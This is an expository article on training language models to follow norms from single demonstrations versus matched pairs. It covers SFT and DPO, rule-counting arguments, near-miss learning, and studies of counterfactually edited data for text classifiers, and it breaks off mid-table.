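# Matched pairs or single demonstrations: teaching behavioral norms to language models by example

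## Demonstrations, pairs and the training methods that use them

Developers teach a language model much of its conduct by example. They collect situations and responses, then adjust the model until it responds in the same way. To teach a norm, a rule about which actions are acceptable in which situations, they can show acceptable actions one at a time, or they can show an acceptable and an unacceptable action side by side in the same situation. The American children's comic *Goofus and Gallant* has used the second method to teach manners since 1940. In the left panel Goofus does something rude or careless, and in the right panel Gallant handles the same situation politely. For many years a caption told readers which boy to copy.

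Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, turned the comic into training data. They took 1,387 short texts from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and labeled what Gallant does as normative and what Goofus does as non-normative. They replaced the names with pronouns so that a classifier could not use them to infer the label. Their best classifier used BERT, an early language model. After training on half of the texts, it labeled 90.8% of the other half correctly, up from 61.4% without that training. Twenty people who did the same task matched the comic's labels 81.8% of the time. With no further training, the classifier also reached 74.1% on plot ideas from an old handbook for fiction writers and 65.0% on summaries of science fiction stories.

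Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, trained BERT on 832 texts from a later version of the corpus and tested it on the remaining 555, where it scored 94.05%. That score warrants some caution, because their best text classifier scored only 72.9% on the smaller set of texts that came with usable images. That set had 655 training texts, and a difference of 177 does not obviously explain a gap of 21 points.

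None of these classifiers learned from pairs. Each took a single text as input and returned a label, so the researchers lost the comic's side-by-side comparison when they prepared the data. Al Nahian and colleagues mention a text that was hard for their model to classify, in which a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke the camera and that he is sorry. The text combines a bad act, breaking the camera, with a good one, admitting it. A child reading the strip can look at the other panel to see which act the lesson is about, but the classifier received only the one text. Its task was still easier than a language model's, since it only had to label descriptions of actions and never had to choose an action.

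### Four kinds of example

Suppose an AI assistant at a company has access to the mail and the customer records. An employee asks it to forward a customer's file to someone outside the company. The norm is that the assistant may send the file only if the customer has consented.

A demonstration is one situation with one acceptable action and no unacceptable alternative. An action pair is one situation with two actions, one acceptable and one not. A situation pair is two situations that differ in one fact that changes which action is right. A tied pair is one situation with two equally acceptable actions that differ only in irrelevant features. The table gives an example of each.

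| Kind of example | Situation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Dana in sales writes, "Please forward Mr. Ruiz's file to the broker at Halden." His record reads, "Consent to share: no." | Acceptable: the assistant keeps the file and replies, "I haven't sent the file, because Mr. Ruiz has not consented. I can ask him." |
| Action pair | The same request and the same record, "Consent to share: no." | Acceptable: the assistant keeps the file and replies, "I haven't sent the file, because Mr. Ruiz has not consented. I can ask him." Unacceptable: it sends the file and replies, "I've sent the file to the broker at Halden." |
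| Situation pair | The same request twice, once with the record "Consent to share: no" and once with "Consent to share: yes." | With "no," the assistant keeps the file and offers to ask Mr. Ruiz. With "yes," it sends the file and confirms this to Dana. |
| Tied pair | The same request, with the record "Consent to share: no." | Both acceptable: the assistant keeps the file and replies either "I haven't sent the file, because Mr. Ruiz has not consented. I can ask him," or "Hi Dana, I'm so sorry, but I've had to hold on to this file for now, because Mr. Ruiz has not consented to our sharing it. I'd be very happy to ask him." |

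People who write about "contrastive" data often don't distinguish action pairs, which keep the situation fixed and vary what the assistant does, from situation pairs, which vary the facts so that the right action changes with them. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a model write 7,137 situation pairs from a document describing how it ought to behave. The two tasks in each pair differ in one key fact, such as whether anyone had authorized the agent to act.

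Tied pairs, in which both responses have equal value, come from research on preference data. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proposed training on them in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) define a tied pair as two responses that have identical core features, the ones on which the preference depends, but differ in other features. The training format cannot record a draw, so each response has an equal chance of being labeled the winner. Most developers throw such pairs away, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

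A situation pair or an action pair can also be a minimal pair, whose members differ only in the feature that decides the label. The situation pair in the table comes close, because only one word in the record changes. Action pairs are seldom minimal unless someone designs them to be. When a developer samples two answers from a model and asks someone which is better, the answers usually differ in length, tone and content at once.

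### Learning from demonstrations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set of demonstrations and raises the probability of each demonstrated response. Its loss, the number that training pushes down, is

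$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the situation, written as a prompt, and $y$ is the demonstrated response, which has $T$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ denotes the probabilities the model assigns with those parameters. Researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy because it determines what the model does in each situation.

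Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes SFT as a per-token update in which the model learns to predict the next token in text close to the examples. The loss contains no term for bad responses. Because probabilities sum to one, making the reply that keeps Mr. Ruiz's file more likely lowers the combined probability of all other replies, but the loss does not single out the reply that sends the file.

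### Learning from comparisons

To learn from two responses at once, a developer needs an assumption about how comparisons come about. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

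The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to," and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each is preferred half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher is preferred 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher is preferred 95% of the time. Under this model, people should often disagree about close cases, and they do. OpenAI's researchers reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

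That work also set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. They then had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and split each ranking into pairs. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores a response to a prompt. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one, so the loss falls as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores.

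A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that chases its scores too hard can drift into strange text. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average in this formula is over prompts and the model's own responses to them. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, normally straight after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

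Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model. For any reward, the best policy under the penalized objective has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the best policy for that reward. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses that nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and when both responses answer the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

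$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w)-u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad u_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now a set of action pairs. The implicit reward of a response, $u_\theta(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began. The margin is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's.

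At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of keeping the file by 4 and lowers that of sending it by 6. The margin is then 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues derive that each pair's update has weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore change the model little.

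Because $Z(x)$ cancels only when two responses share a prompt, DPO accepts action pairs and tied pairs but cannot directly compare the two halves of a situation pair, whose prompts differ. A developer can split a situation pair into two demonstrations, or can write the wrong action for each half to get two action pairs, one in which keeping the file is right and one in which sending it is. Zhang and colleagues split their pairs into demonstrations when they used SFT. Their model also wrote a successful response and failing ones for every task, but they used these only to check the tasks and discarded them before training.

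According to Lambert, modern RLHF-trained models always go through SFT first, and other methods follow. Tülu 3, a model whose developers published the full recipe, was trained on about a million SFT examples and then about a million preference pairs. Deleting the unacceptable action from any action pair leaves a demonstration. When Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model to use as the reference, they made one by training on the preferred responses alone.

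### Spurious features and the question of cost

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. Suppose that in a thousand action pairs about customer files, every reply that withholds the file contains an apology and no reply that sends the file contains one. Because apologizing predicts the label perfectly, a model could lower its DPO loss by learning to apologize, and later apologize while sending a file without consent. Length can also be a spurious feature if the acceptable replies are always longer. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove for a simplified class of models that more data of the same kind does not fix the problem.

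The comic has this problem to a mild degree. Al Nahian and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier, which detects only whether a text sounds positive or negative, on their 555 test texts. It got 62.46% right, compared with about 50% by chance. Pleasant wording goes with Gallant somewhat more often than with Goofus, though it doesn't make an action right.

Someone with a norm to teach and a limited budget needs to know which kind of example, at equal cost, is better at making a model follow the norm in situations absent from its training data. A thousand action pairs contain twice as many written actions as a thousand demonstrations, so a fair equal-cost comparison might be with two thousand demonstrations, which would cover twice as many situations. But the unacceptable action may cost almost nothing if the model already produces it unprompted, and Rafailov and colleagues note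 that people often find it easier to judge two responses than to write a good one.

To follow the norm, the assistant must send the file when Mr. Ruiz has agreed and withhold it when he has not. If the test covered only the second case, an assistant that refuses every request would pass. The new situations should differ in more than the customer's name. For example, Mr. Ruiz might have given his consent in an old email, or he might have withdrawn it last week. If an experimenter trains one model with SFT on demonstrations and another with DPO on action pairs, both the examples and the loss differ, so either could explain a difference in the results.

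## What one demonstration leaves open and what a pair settles

Leaving the loss aside for now, we can picture a learner that lists every rule that might be the norm and crosses one out when an example contradicts it. The fewer rules are left, the more the examples have settled.

### Counting the rules that still fit

Take the demonstration from the consent example. The assistant keeps Mr. Ruiz's file and replies, "I haven't sent the file, because Mr. Ruiz has not consented. I can ask him." A learner might notice eight features of this action:

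- The file stays where it is.
- The reply tells Dana what happened to the file.
- It mentions the missing consent.
- It names Mr. Ruiz.
- It offers to ask him.
- It has two sentences.
- It uses the first person.
- It opens without a greeting.

Suppose the learner knows that the rule has the form "an action is acceptable if and only if all the features in some set are present," but doesn't know which set. Eight features have 2⁸ = 256 subsets. Excluding the empty set, which would make every action acceptable, leaves 255 possible rules. The demonstration has all eight features, so it satisfies all 255. These include the correct rule for this situation, that the file must stay where it is, but also a rule that a reply must name the customer and have two sentences.

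The learner then sees an unacceptable action, in which the assistant sends the file and replies, "I've sent the file, although Mr. Ruiz has not consented. I can ask him." This action lacks only one of the eight features, the file staying where it is. The 127 rules that don't require this feature would have accepted the action, so the learner eliminates them and keeps the other 128. It now knows that the file has to stay, but not whether any of the other seven features matter. For example, the rule "the file must stay and the reply must have two sentences" still fits.

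Tied pairs, in which both replies are equally acceptable, can identify the correct rule. If adding "Hi Dana" to the front of the reply makes it no better or worse, the correct rule can't require the absence of a greeting, and 64 rules remain. A tied pair that drops the offer to ask Mr. Ruiz leaves 32. Each further tied pair that drops another feature halves the number again, so after seven tied pairs in total, only the correct rule is left.

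The unacceptable action excluded so many rules because it lacked only one feature. If it had lacked several, the learner could have inferred only that at least one of them matters.

| Features the unacceptable action lacks | Rules it excludes | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 128 |
| 2 | 63 | 192 |
| 5 | 7 | 248 |
| 8 | 0 | 255 |

A more natural unacceptable reply, "I've sent the file to the broker at Halden," belongs in the row for five because it differs from the acceptable reply in five ways: it sends the file, and it doesn't mention consent, name Mr. Ruiz, offer to ask him or use two sentences. An action pair with this reply excludes only 7 of the 255 rules.

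Demonstrations alone can settle some of these questions. The second reply in a tied pair is another demonstration, and a single reply that kept the file and lacked the other seven features would replace all seven tied pairs. But suppose the company also requires the assistant to mention the missing consent. Every acceptable action then also satisfies the laxer rule that the file must be kept, so no number of demonstrations can contradict that rule. To rule it out, the learner has to see an action that keeps the file but is unacceptable because it doesn't mention the missing consent.

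A learner that weighs probabilities could still guess which features are required. If a thousand demonstrations all mention consent, a requirement explains this better than coincidence does. But those replies may also all open without a greeting, and by the same reasoning the learner would conclude that leaving out the greeting is required too.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a class of rules as the number of labeled examples a teacher needs to single out any rule in the class, if the teacher picks the examples well and the learner discards every rule that contradicts them. For rules that require several features at once, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* reports their result as min(*r* + 2, *n* + 1), where *n* is the number of features and *r* is the number that matter. Two of the *r* + 2 examples can be acceptable ones that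 agree on the features that matter and differ on all the others. The other *r* are unacceptable, and each fails exactly one condition. A norm with more conditions therefore needs more unacceptable examples but no more acceptable ones. The result assumes that the learner has the complete list of features, which nobody can write down for ordinary text.

It can also matter whether the learner knows how the teacher chose the contrast. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, study a learner that asks about one case at a time and receives both the answer and a second case with the opposite answer. Suppose an assistant may approve refunds up to some limit between $0 and $1,000. A learner that asks about single amounts and halves the range each time finds the limit to within a dollar in about ten questions. If the learner knows that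 each answer comes with the closest amount at which the answer changes, it needs only one question, because that amount is the limit.

The gain disappears if the second amount merely lies within a distance the learner has chosen. Mansouri and colleagues show that the number of questions then grows just as it does without contrasting cases. So the learner gains from knowing that no closer contrast exists. Neither SFT nor DPO gives a language model this information, so the model processes a minimal pair like any other pair.

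### Near misses, for programs and for people

Patrick Winston called such an example a "near miss" in his MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). His program learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes one of its lessons. The teacher first shows the program an arch, and the program stores a description in which two upright blocks support a third. The teacher then presents a structure whose uprights touch each other and tells the program that this is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds the contact between the uprights, and marks contact as forbidden. The teacher next presents a structure whose uprights don't support the top block and tells the program that this isn't an arch either, so the program marks support as required.

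The last scene is an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the teacher says it is acceptable. The program searches its memory for the smallest class that contains both bricks and wedges, which is "prism," and changes its description of an arch to a prism resting on two upright blocks that do not touch. Like a tied pair, the wedge shows that a difference doesn't matter. *Concept Learning* later argued that Winston's program was in effect learning conjunctive concepts, which are rules that require several features together, like the 255 above.

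Winston's program needed near misses because it changed its description after every example. If a structure had failed to be an arch in three ways at once, the program would have had to guess which one to forbid. A person can often guess well, so people may not need such carefully chosen examples.

Research on human learning suggests that people benefit from contrast, though the kind of contrast matters. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) describes variation theory, which holds that people learn a concept when they see both its critical and its superficial features vary. Someone who defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between can learn from a grilled cheese that the meat is a superficial feature.

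In *Near-Miss versus Surface-Different Comparisons in Analogical Learning and Generalization*, Nokes and Ross (2007) compared two ways of practicing. They taught thirty people four principles of probability, such as how to count permutations. For each principle, participants read a worked example and then solved practice problems. For two of the principles, the practice problems were near misses, which kept the story of the worked example but swapped the roles of the objects in it. If the example assigned mechanics to cars, the practice problem might assign cars to mechanics. For the other two principles, the practice problems swapped the roles and changed the story as well. The test used new stories. On some questions, participants filled in the values for the correct formula, which they were given, and on others they chose the formula. Nokes and Ross divided the participants into stronger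 and weaker learners by their practice scores.

| Learners | Practice problems | Score for filling in the formula | Score for choosing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Near misses | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Stronger | New stories | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Weaker | Near misses | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Weaker | New stories | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Weaker learners who had studied near misses were better at applying a principle, while those who had studied new stories were better at recognizing which principle to apply. Nokes and Ross had predicted this pattern for everyone, but the stronger learners did better on both tests after near misses. With about fifteen people in each group, the differences are suggestive at most. These near misses were also pairs of solvable problems, not a right and a wrong solution to one problem, so they resemble situation pairs more than action pairs.

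If something similar holds for language models, closely matched examples might help an assistant apply the consent rule, while varied situations might help it recognize that the rule applies, such as when Dana asks it to read the file aloud instead of forwarding it. A developer with a fixed budget would have to give up some of one to include more of the other.

### What SFT and DPO do with the same features

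A language model doesn't cross rules off a list. Training nudges its parameters a little after each batch of examples, and the direction of the nudge depends on the loss. The simplest setting in which to compare SFT and DPO is a log-linear model, where each feature of a response has a weight that makes the response more or less likely. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, derive most of what follows for this model:

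$$\pi_v(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(v\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)}{Z_v(x)}$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ lists the features of response $y$ in situation $x$, and $v$ lists their weights. All weights start at zero, so the model begins as the reference policy. $Z_v(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

SFT follows the gradient of the demonstrated response's log-probability, which in this model is

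$$g_{\text{SFT}}=\phi(x,y)-\bar{\phi}_v(x)$$

The last term, $\bar{\phi}_v(x)$, is the average of the features over the model's own responses to the same prompt. Training on a demonstration therefore implicitly contrasts it with what the model would have done by itself, and does not reinforce a feature that all of the model's responses already have.

For an action pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, one DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

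$$\Delta v=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\, v\cdot\delta)\;\delta,\qquad \delta=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$$

The step points along $\delta$, the difference between the two responses' features. A feature that both responses have to the same degree cancels, so its weight doesn't change.

In the consent example, suppose that before training the assistant withholds the file in 30% of its responses to Dana's request, names Mr. Ruiz in 40% and always uses the first person. The loose pair contrasts the same demonstration as before with "I've sent the file to the broker at Halden." The close pair contrasts it with "I've sent the file, although Mr. Ruiz has not consented. I can ask him."

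| Feature | Demonstration | Model's average | SFT direction | DPO direction, loose pair | DPO direction, close pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the file | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Names Mr. Ruiz | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the first person | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SFT pushes the model toward naming the customer almost as hard as it pushes it toward keeping the file. The loose pair is no improvement, since it pushes equally hard toward both. Only the close pair singles out the feature that matters. (At the start of training, DPO multiplies these directions by $\beta/2$, which changes the size of the step but not the proportions.)

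The formulas also imply that if a developer samples the losing response at random from the model, the average DPO update at the first step is a scaled copy of the SFT update, because the losers' average features equal the model's. Developers usually keep only samples that someone has judged to be worse, and this selection changes the update's direction. Under these formulas, an action pair initially improves on a demonstration only to the extent that someone has selected or written the unacceptable action.

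The two methods diverge later in training. SFT stops pushing on a feature once the model shows it as often as the demonstrations do. If three quarters of the demonstrations name the customer, SFT pulls the model toward naming the customer three quarters of the time, whether or not the name matters. DPO has no target frequency and keeps pushing along $\delta$, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

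All of this is exact only for the log-linear model. To connect it to a real network, Cai and colleagues define each feature as the effect of one network parameter on the reply's log-probability at the start of training. The model matches the network closely at first but becomes less accurate as the parameters change. Two replies that share most of their words may not share these features. Training on almost identical replies can also have unwanted effects on individual tokens, which matters when choosing a loss.

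### What a pair leaves open

A model can learn anything that differs between the two halves of a pair. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with the programming task of returning the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another finds the largest number but returns zero if that number is negative. Each program can be described by two features. The first is 1 if the program picks the maximum and −1 if it picks the minimum. The second is 1 if the program replaces a negative result with zero, and 0 otherwise. The correct program is then (1, 0), and the wrong ones are (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Subtracting the first wrong program from the correct one gives (2, 0), so that pair strengthens picking the maximum. Subtracting the second gives (0, −1), so that pair only discourages replacing negative results with zero.

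The same arithmetic applies to unintended differences. If only the acceptable reply contains an apology, the apology becomes part of $\delta$. This is one of two ways DPO can pick up a spurious feature.

Two similar responses don't necessarily make a useful contrast either. In their main experiments, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct programs, then ran DPO with a correct program as the winner and a failed one as the loser, changing only the source of the failed programs. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 58.2% of new problems when the losers were its own failures after fine-tuning, and 62.6% when they came from a 3-billion-parameter model. It solved 60.9% when the losers were gibberish of matching length.

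Cai and colleagues suggest that the model's own failures were too similar to the correct answers to provide much contrast. The failures did not form minimal pairs with the correct answers, because a failed program can resemble the correct one and still differ from it in many places besides the bug. The result suggests that a more plausible mistake may not always make a better unacceptable action, but it is uncertain whether this carries over from programming to norms.

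An action pair also holds the situation fixed, so the model can't learn from it which facts about the situation matter. In both halves of the consent pair, the record reads "no," Dana works in sales, and the recipient is a broker. A model that had learned never to send anything to brokers, or never to send files, would also rank the two responses correctly.

In the log-linear model, let one feature be 1 if the assistant keeps the file, and let another be 1 if its action fits the record (keeping the file on "no" and sending it on "yes"). When the record says "no," the acceptable action is (1, 1) and the unacceptable one is (0, 0). Their difference is (1, 1), so DPO strengthens a general habit of keeping files as much as it strengthens dependence on the record. When the record says "yes," sending the file is (0, 1) and keeping it is (1, 0), so the difference is (−1, 1). The two differences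 sum to (0, 2), so the general habit cancels and only the dependence on the record remains.

Demonstrating both cases has a similar effect. Suppose the untrained assistant sends the file 70% of the time, whatever the record says. The SFT direction is (0.7, 0.7) for the demonstration with "no" and (−0.3, 0.3) for the one with "yes," for a total of (0.4, 1). The first component offsets the assistant's tendency to send files too often, and the second, which is larger, pushes it toward following the record. To teach this part of the norm, a developer has to include both records in the data, whether or not the data also includes unacceptable actions.

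## What edited pairs did to spurious correlations in text classifiers

From 2019 to about 2023, researchers working on text classifiers ran an early large-scale test of learning from matched examples. They had people edit labeled texts just enough to change the correct label, then trained classifiers on the originals and the edited copies together, which they called counterfactually augmented data. Each original and its edited copy form a situation pair, meaning two inputs that call for different outputs. The experiments show when such pairs remove a spurious correlation and when they strengthen one, but they can't show whether the pairs would teach an assistant to act well, because a classifier only outputs a label.

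### Flipping a label with as few changes as possible

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, while keeping each review coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. Some workers changed the star rating. Others put quotation marks around a word of praise to make it sarcastic, or added a remark such as "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes." When two workers edited the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed.

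The training set had 1,707 original reviews and one revision of each. The table gives the percentage of test reviews labeled correctly by a support vector machine (SVM), a simple linear classifier that gives each word a weight, and by BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test reviews | SVM, revised test reviews | BERT, original test reviews | BERT, revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
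| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than chance on the revised ones, and doubling the number of originals barely helped. One reason is that it had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Workers had no reason to change these words, so a revised horror review still contains "horror" but has the opposite label. When the original and revised reviews are combined, the word appears equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either. BERT, which had been pretrained on a large amount of other text, depended much less on such words.

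Each classifier scored between one and two points lower on original reviews when trained on the combined data than when trained on the same number of original reviews. But the combined data improved BERT's accuracy on other kinds of text. It labeled 85.1% of Amazon product reviews correctly instead of 80.0%, 82.9% of tweets instead of 79.3%, and 89.4% of Yelp reviews instead of 85.3%.

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), conflicts with it or does neither. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. The data came from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with hypotheses written by crowdworkers. In one pair, the premise was "Students are inside of a lecture hall" and the hypothesis was "Students are indoors," an entailment. A worker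 changed the hypothesis to a contradiction by putting the students on a soccer field. Workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, so each original pair had four edited copies.

SNLI's writers often used words like "no" and "never" in contradictions, so a classifier can guess many labels from the hypothesis alone. A small neural network that saw only hypotheses got 69.0% of the SNLI test set right after training on 500,000 items. The same network, trained on 8,300 original and edited items, got 44.0%. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

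Some of that fall comes from the smaller training set, since the same network scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 unedited items. The fair comparison is 60.2% with 44.0%. The remaining drop follows almost directly from the design. When workers edit only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, so no classifier could learn the label from the hypothesis in those items. The drop confirms that the edits removed the shortcut from the data, but it doesn't show what a classifier learns instead. BERT's results are better evidence of that, because it saw both sentences. On items with an edited premise, it got 64.6% right after training on the combined data and 44.6% after training on the same number of unedited items. On ordinary SNLI items, it scored 73.5% after the combined data and 77.8% after the unedited data.

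### Why an edit should help

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) later gave a causal explanation. Suppose that a reviewer's opinion determines the label and that genre is only correlated with the opinion. A linear classifier that measured the opinion perfectly would give genre no weight. Real classifiers measure it imperfectly, so they give genre some weight because it helps predict the part of the opinion they missed. If an editor reverses the opinion in each review and leaves the genre alone, genre carries no information about the label across the original and edited reviews, however poorly the classifier measures opinion.

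To test this account, the researchers replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. If the words that workers had edited determined the label, replacing them should reduce accuracy most on unfamiliar kinds of text. Replacing all the edited words lowered an SVM's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. Replacing all the other words instead lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell 31.4 points when the edited words were replaced and 13.6 when the other words were, so it too relied more on the edited words. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used automatic methods to pick out the important words, so people seem to have contributed something that those methods missed.

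### The same number of ordinary examples

The gains on sentiment did not carry over to inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa (a successor to BERT pretrained on more text) on each of three sets: the 8,300 original and edited items, 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, and the 1,700 originals alone. They tested it on MNLI, which has the same task but uses sentences from ten other sources. Adding the edited items to the originals improved results, but training on 8,300 ordinary items worked just as well.

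An edited copy repeats most of its original, so it adds less variety than a new item does. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 different four-word sequences in the edited set and 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. They also ran a test that appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the right answer. The model trained on edited data did worse on this test than both of the others, including the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the extra 6,600 items had made it less reliable there.

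Whether edits are worth buying depends on their price. Huang and colleagues assume that a worker takes about as long to write an edit as to write a new item, and on that assumption they see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still recommend edited items for testing, where researchers call an item and its edits a contrast set.

Later work found the same difference between sentiment and inference tasks. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared training on edited data with training on equal amounts of unedited data, using the standard loss for classifiers. On unfamiliar sentiment data, the edits raised BERT's average accuracy from 85.4% to 86.3% and RoBERTa's from 87.1% to 87.7%. On unfamiliar inference data, BERT's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 52.7%, and RoBERTa's fell from 64.7% to 63.8%. One likely reason is that a film review expresses its opinion in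 many places, so a worker has to edit many of them to reverse it, while changing a single word can change the label of an inference example.

### Why partial edits can backfire

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explained the disappointing results with a small mathematical model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, equally often. Each example has robust features $x_r$, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to the label can change outside the training data. In the training data both kinds scatter around a mean that has the sign of the label:

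$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\, I)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the means for the label 1, and $I$ means that every feature varies independently around its mean with a variance of 1. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the sum. Least-squares regression sets the weights to

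$$\hat{w} = \mathrm{Cov}(x,x)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

This formula does not distinguish robust features from spurious ones. Both predict the label, so both receive weight in proportion to their means.

An edit adds a vector to the example and flips the label:

$$(x,\; y)\;\rightarrow\;(x + y z,\; -y)$$

The edit vector $z$ lists how far each feature moves. The ideal edit, $z = (-2\mu_r,\, 0)$, moves the robust features from one label's mean to the other's and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Every value of a spurious feature then occurs once with each label, in the original and in its edited copy. The feature therefore has zero covariance with the label, and the classifier gives it zero weight without anyone having to identify it as spurious.

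If there are two robust features and the editors change only the first, the second stays the same while the label flips, just as a spurious feature does. The regression therefore gives both the unedited robust feature and the spurious feature a weight of zero.

In a small numerical example, a film review has three features. The adjectives and the remarks about the plot are robust features, with means of 0.6 and 0.8. Genre is spurious and has a mean of 1. The last three columns of the table give the classifier's accuracy on new reviews in which genre predicts the label as before, doesn't predict it, or predicts the opposite label.

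| Training data | Weights (adjectives, plot, genre) | Genre as before | Genre unrelated | Genre reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
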